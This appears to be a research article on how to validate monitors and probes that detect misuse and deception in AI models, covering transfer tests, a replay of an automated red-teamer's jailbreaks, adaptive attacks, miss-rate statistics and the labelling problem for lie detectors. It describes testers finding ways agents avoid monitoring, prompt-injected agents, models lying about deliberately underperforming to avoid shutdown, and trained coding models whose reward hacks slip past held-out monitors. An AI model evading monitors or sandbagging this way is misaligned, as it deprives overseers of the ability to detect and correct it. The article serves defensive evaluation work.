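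A probe trained only on campaign conversations did much worse outside the campaign, scoring 0.937 on new campaign conversations but 0.698 on deployment and vendor conversations. Training on slightly fewer passages, drawn from all the sources, raised the deployment and vendor score to 0.836 and lowered the campaign score by only 0.007, so the gain came from the variety of the data.

### The same attacks, counted two ways

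For the attack test, the researchers used Shade, Gray Swan's automated red-teamer. Shade had attacked Beam 15,507 times, trying to elicit 88 harmful behaviors, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, and had succeeded 1,282 times. The researchers replayed the successful attacks to see which the probe would have flagged by the end of Beam's response.

| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
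| Unflagged successes, out of 15,507 attempts | 1,282 (8.27%) | 87 (0.56%) |
| Behaviors with at least one unflagged success, out of 88 | 77 (88%) | 16 (18%) |

Both rows describe the same attacks, probe and threshold. The probe removed 93 percent of the problem as measured in the first row, but the second row shows that an attacker could still achieve almost one in five of the harmful behaviors at least once.

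The two rows differ because the misses were concentrated in a few behaviors. The 87 unflagged successes affected only 16 of the 77 behaviors that Shade achieved, whereas a random spread would have affected about 52. If Shade made equally many attempts at each behavior, about 3.1 percent of attempts at those 16 succeeded without a flag, more than five times the average of 0.56 percent. Someone who can try repeatedly therefore has a far better chance than 0.56 percent of achieving one of those 16 behaviors without a flag, but may have almost no chance with the other 72.

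Shade adapted its attacks to Beam but received no feedback from the probe, so its attacks were a fixed set for the probe, as the red-teaming prompts were for most monitors in the Gemini study. The probe had also been trained on other conversations supplied by Gray Swan, so Shade's attacks may have resembled its training data more than an unrelated attacker's would.

The result also depends on the threshold. At the threshold used for the replay, the probe flagged 0.56 percent of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, which an operator could probably accept. It flagged about 19 percent of harmless test conversations from Gray Swan, though that sample was small. With a stricter threshold, meant to flag at most 1 percent of harmless conversations, the probe caught 65.0 percent of harmful passages in the main test, down from 93.1 percent. It would presumably have missed more of Shade's successes too.

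A flag also has to come in time. In the 0.56 percent figure, every flag raised before the end of the response counts as a successful block. If only flags raised before the answer begins count, the figure rises to 0.72 percent.

### Attacks aimed at the monitor

Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attacks adapted to each defense got past most of the published defenses it tested, many of which had very low attack success rates in their original evaluations.

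It would be more useful here to compare a single probe's detection rates for attacks that take the probe into account and attacks that don't. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reported both rates in June 2026, but in November its author, Subhadip Mitra, announced that errors in the evaluation code mean the study's empirical results are not supported. Its comparison therefore can't be used, and neither can its figures on how probes differ between model families and transfer from chat models to base models.

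Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments. Some defenses act only when one layer's activations stop resembling harmless ones. They will miss any attack whose activations still resemble harmless ones, even if they check every token. But this is nearly true by definition, and a developer can't use it to estimate how hard such attacks are to find.

Developers test recorded and live attacks separately. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, which starts with activation probes and passes cases on to a reviewing model, an investigating agent and eventually people. It lists three separate kinds of evaluation: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring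 Systems*, that testers with deep access had found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring.

Real misuse can also go undetected in a service that has passed such tests. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional monitor at Anthropic that prompts Claude to assess each conversation right after it responds. Since June 2026, this monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had missed. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1 percent false positive rate, it flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Those percentages measure agreement between two monitors, so they leave out misuse that both miss.

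## What each test can support when a monitor is validated

No single test covers every way a monitor can fail, so a developer should decide what the monitor has to do before choosing a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has developers first write down the requirement, including which people the safeguards must stop and under what assumptions, then collect evidence and decide whether it is enough. The table applies the same idea to monitors.

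| Claim about the monitor | Test it needs | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It works on this data | New labelled cases from the same source | Every other source |
| It works on new data | Several datasets from sources that played no part in training the monitor or setting its threshold | Shifts that nobody sampled, and anyone who searches for misses |
| It resists a user with a given budget | Adaptive attacks on the whole service by people or programs with at least that budget | Larger budgets, better methods, and users who share what they find |
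| It survives training pressure | Training models against it at least as hard as the developer plans to, with a separate way to tell whether they misbehave | Longer training, other tasks and more capable models |
| It catches a model that hides on purpose | Models that demonstrably know what they are hiding and have practised evading the monitor | Whether future models will hide things in the same way |

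Every row also needs a threshold fixed in advance and a stated false positive rate. The work on backdoors showed that black-box tests can't rule out a deliberately planted weakness.

### When natural-shift tests are enough

If nobody is trying to hide the misbehavior, a transfer test estimates how much of it the monitor will miss. For example, if a model gives 50,000 sycophantic answers a month and its monitor misses 4 percent of such answers on new data, about 2,000 will get past it each month.

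Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make a similar distinction between sycophancy and strategic deception in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Sycophancy is visible in a model's behavior, so developers can measure and reduce it with ordinary training. A model that deceives strategically might try to defeat those measurements. However, sycophancy is no longer the easy case once a developer trains the model against the sycophancy monitor.

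Transfer tests are also an inexpensive way to screen monitors that will face adversaries. If a monitor misses 30 percent of bad cases on some topic, an attacker who switches to that topic and makes three independent attempts has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one past the monitor. A developer would gain little by paying red-teamers to confirm this weakness.

This reasoning assumes that the attacker can submit the kind of input on which the monitor fails. If a service processes English insurance claims and rejects everything else, its monitor's failure on Turkish poetry isn't evidence of how well the monitor resists fraudsters, who have to submit an English claim. But the developer then has to test whatever rejects the other inputs, because the monitor's security depends on it.

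It also assumes that the monitor fails by missing bad cases. The lie detectors trained on MASK transferred badly mainly because they raised false alarms. At a fixed detection rate, models trained against them evaded them no more often. If only the threshold is wrong for the new data, resetting it may be enough.

Developers should therefore use transfer tests to reject monitors that fail on data an attacker can reach, but not to rank those that pass. RADAR ranked fifth on unaltered text but had the best worst-case result under attack, so a developer who red-teamed only the top three detectors would have excluded it.

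### Three hundred cases without a miss

Suppose a monitor catches all 300 bad cases in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this happening is

chance of no misses = (1 − p)^300

If the miss rate p is 1 percent, the chance of seeing no misses is 4.9 percent, and it is lower at higher miss rates. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. In general, if there are no misses in n cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n.

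| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The cases have to be independent. If the 300 cases are 30 rewordings of each of ten requests, and the monitor treats all the rewordings of a request alike, the test effectively has ten cases and the limit is 26 percent.

The test cases also have to be new. A developer who fixes each miss and reruns the same 300 cases will eventually get a perfect score, but that score doesn't support a limit on the monitor's miss rate. Trying many monitors causes a similar problem. If 20 monitors each miss 1 percent of cases, and their misses are unrelated, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets a perfect score on 300 cases.

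Above all, the limit applies only to cases from the same distribution as the test cases. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5 percent passes this test 22 percent of the time, and an attacker who finds one of its misses can use it repeatedly. Testing 3,000 cases instead of 300 gives a tighter limit for ordinary traffic but still doesn't limit the miss rate on cases an attacker chooses.

### From a probe's score to a working alarm

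The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets thresholds so that, with 95 percent confidence, the false alarm rate stays within a chosen limit on new cases from the same distribution. Setting such a threshold requires at least 59 independent harmless cases for a 5 percent limit and at least 29 for a 10 percent limit. One of Gao's four test settings, an agent operating business software through a web browser, had only 23. Gao set no threshold there and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

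A monitor's false alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per step or per task. An agent may take many steps in a task, and the monitor can raise a false alarm at each one. If the false alarm rate is 5 percent per step and the steps are independent, a harmless task of ten steps sets off at least one alarm 40 percent of the time, and a task of 20 steps does so 64 percent of the time. If people review whole tasks, the developer needs to set the threshold using the false alarm rate per task.

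Gao distinguishes three claims that a probe's results might support:

- The model's activations contain information about the misbehavior.
- The probe predicts the misbehavior better than a capable monitor that sees only the text available at the same moment.
- The probe works as an alarm, with a threshold fixed in advance, on new cases.

A high AUROC on new cases supports only the first claim. The probes in two of Gao's settings also met the standard for the second claim, but none met the standard for the third.

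One test measured whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in the material it was reading. At a threshold meant to allow 5 percent false alarms, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10 percent false alarms, raised them in 19 and 20 percent of cases. The test was small, with two fewer bad cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set, and it used one model with 7 billion parameters. Each case combined ten attempts at the same task, so the rates for a single attempt would differ.

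Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can give a worse alarm. In another setting, Gao took a probe that predicted whether a model would refuse a request and retrained it to perform well at low false alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection rose from 78 to 81 percent and false alarms fell from 8.7 to 6.7 percent. Gao treats this finding as exploratory because the retraining came after seeing the test results. A version aimed at a 5 percent false alarm rate did worse than the original probe.

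### Reporting success against effort

A single success rate is not enough to support the claim that a monitor resists a user with a given budget. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a curve for each red-teamer. The curve shows how many of a fixed set of harmful requests the person got the model to fulfil as they spent more time evading the safeguards. Account bans would interrupt the exercise, so the developer measures the time needed to get around a ban in a separate test and adds it to the curve.

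The developer then estimates how much the delay reduces the risk. Let r be the number of requests a would-be attacker needs, Q the number per day they would make with an unguarded model, and E(r) the days they would spend evading the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume that

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r/Q days without them

Suppose a harmful project requires 100 requests to a model. At five requests a day, the work takes 20 days with an unguarded model and has a 10 percent chance of success. If evading the safeguards for all 100 requests adds 40 days, the same chance of success takes 60 days. The remaining risk depends on how many people would keep going that long, which experts have to estimate.

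Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests could cause great harm, because one brief lapse would be enough to cause it.

An effort curve means little without the monitor's false positive rate during the test. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behavior by AI agents, a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs at a 2 percent false positive rate but only 18.9 percent at 1 percent. A company could red-team a monitor at the 2 percent rate, deploy it at 1 percent to reduce false alarms, and publish an effort curve that doesn't apply to the deployed monitor.

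A useful report would also say what the attackers knew and what feedback they got. It should include the attackers who failed, because leaving them out makes the monitor look easier to evade than it is. Someone who gives up after 40 hours should count as needing more than 40 hours. The fastest success matters as well as the typical one, since whoever finds a weakness can publish it. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue after release. In their example simulation, the risk crossed the developer's limit three months after an attack that defeated all the safeguards became available. They assume the developer can respond within one month.

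### Is adaptive testing affordable, and what does a pass prove?

Adaptive tests like the two-month exercise described at the start are expensive, and their results start to go out of date when the developer changes the monitor or the model. A research group comparing 20 probe designs can't run such an exercise for each one, so it is reasonable for the group to publish only transfer results.

The work involved is a weaker excuse for skipping adversarial tests when a company is about to rely on one monitor. METR (2026) describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one person with deep access spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Automated attackers have further reduced the work required. Clymer and colleagues consider their procedure practical for developers and describe versions that take less work.

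It is harder to tell how much a pass proves. Suppose 20 red-teamers each spend 40 hours on a monitor and none of them succeeds. By the arithmetic above, up to 14 percent of similar people might still succeed in 40 hours, which is up to 140 of every 1,000 equally skilled and determined users. If the red-teamers were unskilled or badly paid, this weak limit applies only to attackers like them.

Clymer and colleagues try to deal with this by setting conditions for the red team. Its members should on average be more skilled than the people the safeguards must stop, and should have at least as much information and money to work with as those people. They should earn large sums for succeeding and have no stake in the company. The AI Security Institute also recommends that third parties gather or assess the evidence, and that developers repeat the assessment regularly.

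Developers can also test the red team by giving it an older version of the monitor with a known weakness, without telling the team. If the team finds that weakness in ten hours but finds nothing in the new version in 200, that is evidence that the new version is harder to evade. If the team misses the known weakness too, then finding nothing in the new version is very little evidence that it resists evasion.

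### The dispute over labels

All of these tests need correct labels. For misuse, people can usually check whether an answer would help with an attack, but it's much harder to check whether a model is deceiving anyone. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the examples needed to evaluate a detector of strategic deception, by which they mean systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

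Validating a monitor is difficult partly because a false answer can be a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues see no reason to assume that such reflexes resemble strategic deception inside the model, so success at detecting one is weak evidence that a monitor can detect the other.

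A model may also be role-playing. In one MASK scenario, a secret service agent has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be most likely to send it prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher. They raise the same doubt about the insider trading scenario, because the model plays a trading bot there. That scenario is one of those on which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe did well.

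Sometimes a prompt seems to change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting Gemini to say otherwise. When Gemini played the MASK characters, one sentence telling it to stop roleplaying was almost always enough to make it drop the character. The researchers conclude that Gemini's claim to be Qwen may have been sincere, in which case a detector that labeled it a lie would be wrong.

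Hollinsworth and colleagues respond by detecting knowing falsehoods instead of intent. They accept that a model believes something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once they remove a pressure to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Most of their training labels rely on the first criterion. They estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels are wrong, using another language model's judgments as the standard.

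This makes the labels much more reliable but narrows the claim, because the probe isn't meant to catch a model that misleads people with true statements. Smith and colleagues had warned that detecting falsehoods has similar problems, since it is unclear whether a character's lines in a story count as falsehoods.

Labels based on instructions are riskier. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained to recognize that a model has been told to deceive do not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its honest answers.

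Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in testing lie detectors that better labelling can't fully remove. To show that a model is lying, a tester has to show that it believes something other than what it says, which is itself a form of lie detection. Every test set therefore contains only lies that some method can already expose, and the lies that nobody can expose may be harder for a monitor to catch too.

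How much this matters depends on the claim. An operator who wants to know when an agent disables a firewall can label the action and ignore the agent's beliefs. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors, in which a detector is one of several auditing tools and need not detect lying itself. Under the "strong hope", a developer could say, for example, that there is less than a 5 percent chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping. They judge the strong hope to be far out of reach, in large part because of the dispute over labels.

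They name two more obstacles to the last claim in the table. A capable model might recognize a test of lie detectors and lie more clumsily than it would in real use. And a red team usually has far less computing power and data than a developer training a new model, so it may produce lies that are easier to catch. They recommend training models against the detector as the next step, which might make up for some of the difference.

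### Giving the model a reason to misbehave

One proposal for predicting monitor failures in deployment is to test monitors on misbehavior that the monitored model produces because it has something to gain. Scripted lies, or lies that a prompt orders the model to tell, may have features that motivated lies lack. A monitor that does well on scripted lies but badly on motivated ones will probably do badly in deployment.

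Hopkins and colleagues built several tests of this kind. In one, a chess program learns that its developers will shut it down and delete it if its rating passes 1,200. It then chooses a worse move than it otherwise would and has to say whether that was the best it could do. Every model they tested lied more than 76 percent of the time in scenarios like this one about deliberate underperformance, so examples of such lies need not be scarce.

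*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recommends varying both the incentive and the oversight. If a model underperforms only when a high score would disadvantage it, and does so more often when oversight appears absent, a simple reflex is a less likely explanation. A tester can then check whether the monitor catches the cases that depend on the incentive.

The labels remain a problem. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model review their candidate lies with full information, about 25 percent of the labels changed, including 46 percent in one group of sycophancy tests. The monitored model may also recognize that the scenario is a test, as Gemini apparently did with MASK. An incentive to lie is also different from an incentive to evade the monitor, so unless the scenario includes the monitor and gives the model a reason to evade it, the test is closer to a natural shift than to an attack.

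### Checking a held-out monitor during training

The coding experiment described earlier showed that a held-out monitor can fail even though its score never enters the reward, so the developer needs evidence that the monitor can still distinguish good behavior from bad in the trained model.

This requires some tasks where the developer can establish misbehavior without any monitor. In programming, hidden tests can show whether code solves the problem or only passes the visible test. At several points during training, the developer can collect known hacks and known honest solutions from the current model and compare how the held-out monitor scores them. Both groups are needed because a monitor can also fail by starting to flag honest code. If hacks now score below the threshold but the monitor still separates them from honest solutions, a new threshold may be enough.

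For a probe on the model's own activations, *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting results for both the original probe and a refitted one. If only the original fails, the activations still carry the information. If both fail, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

Checking only at the end of training is risky. The monitors that failed in the coding experiment tended to fail gradually, so a few checks during training could have given the developer time to stop. But a developer who makes these checks may be tempted to adjust training whenever the held-out monitor gives a bad result and to keep the version that scores best on it, which would select against that monitor too. One remedy is to decide beforehand how many checks to make and what result would stop the run, and to keep another monitor that nobody consults until training is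 over.
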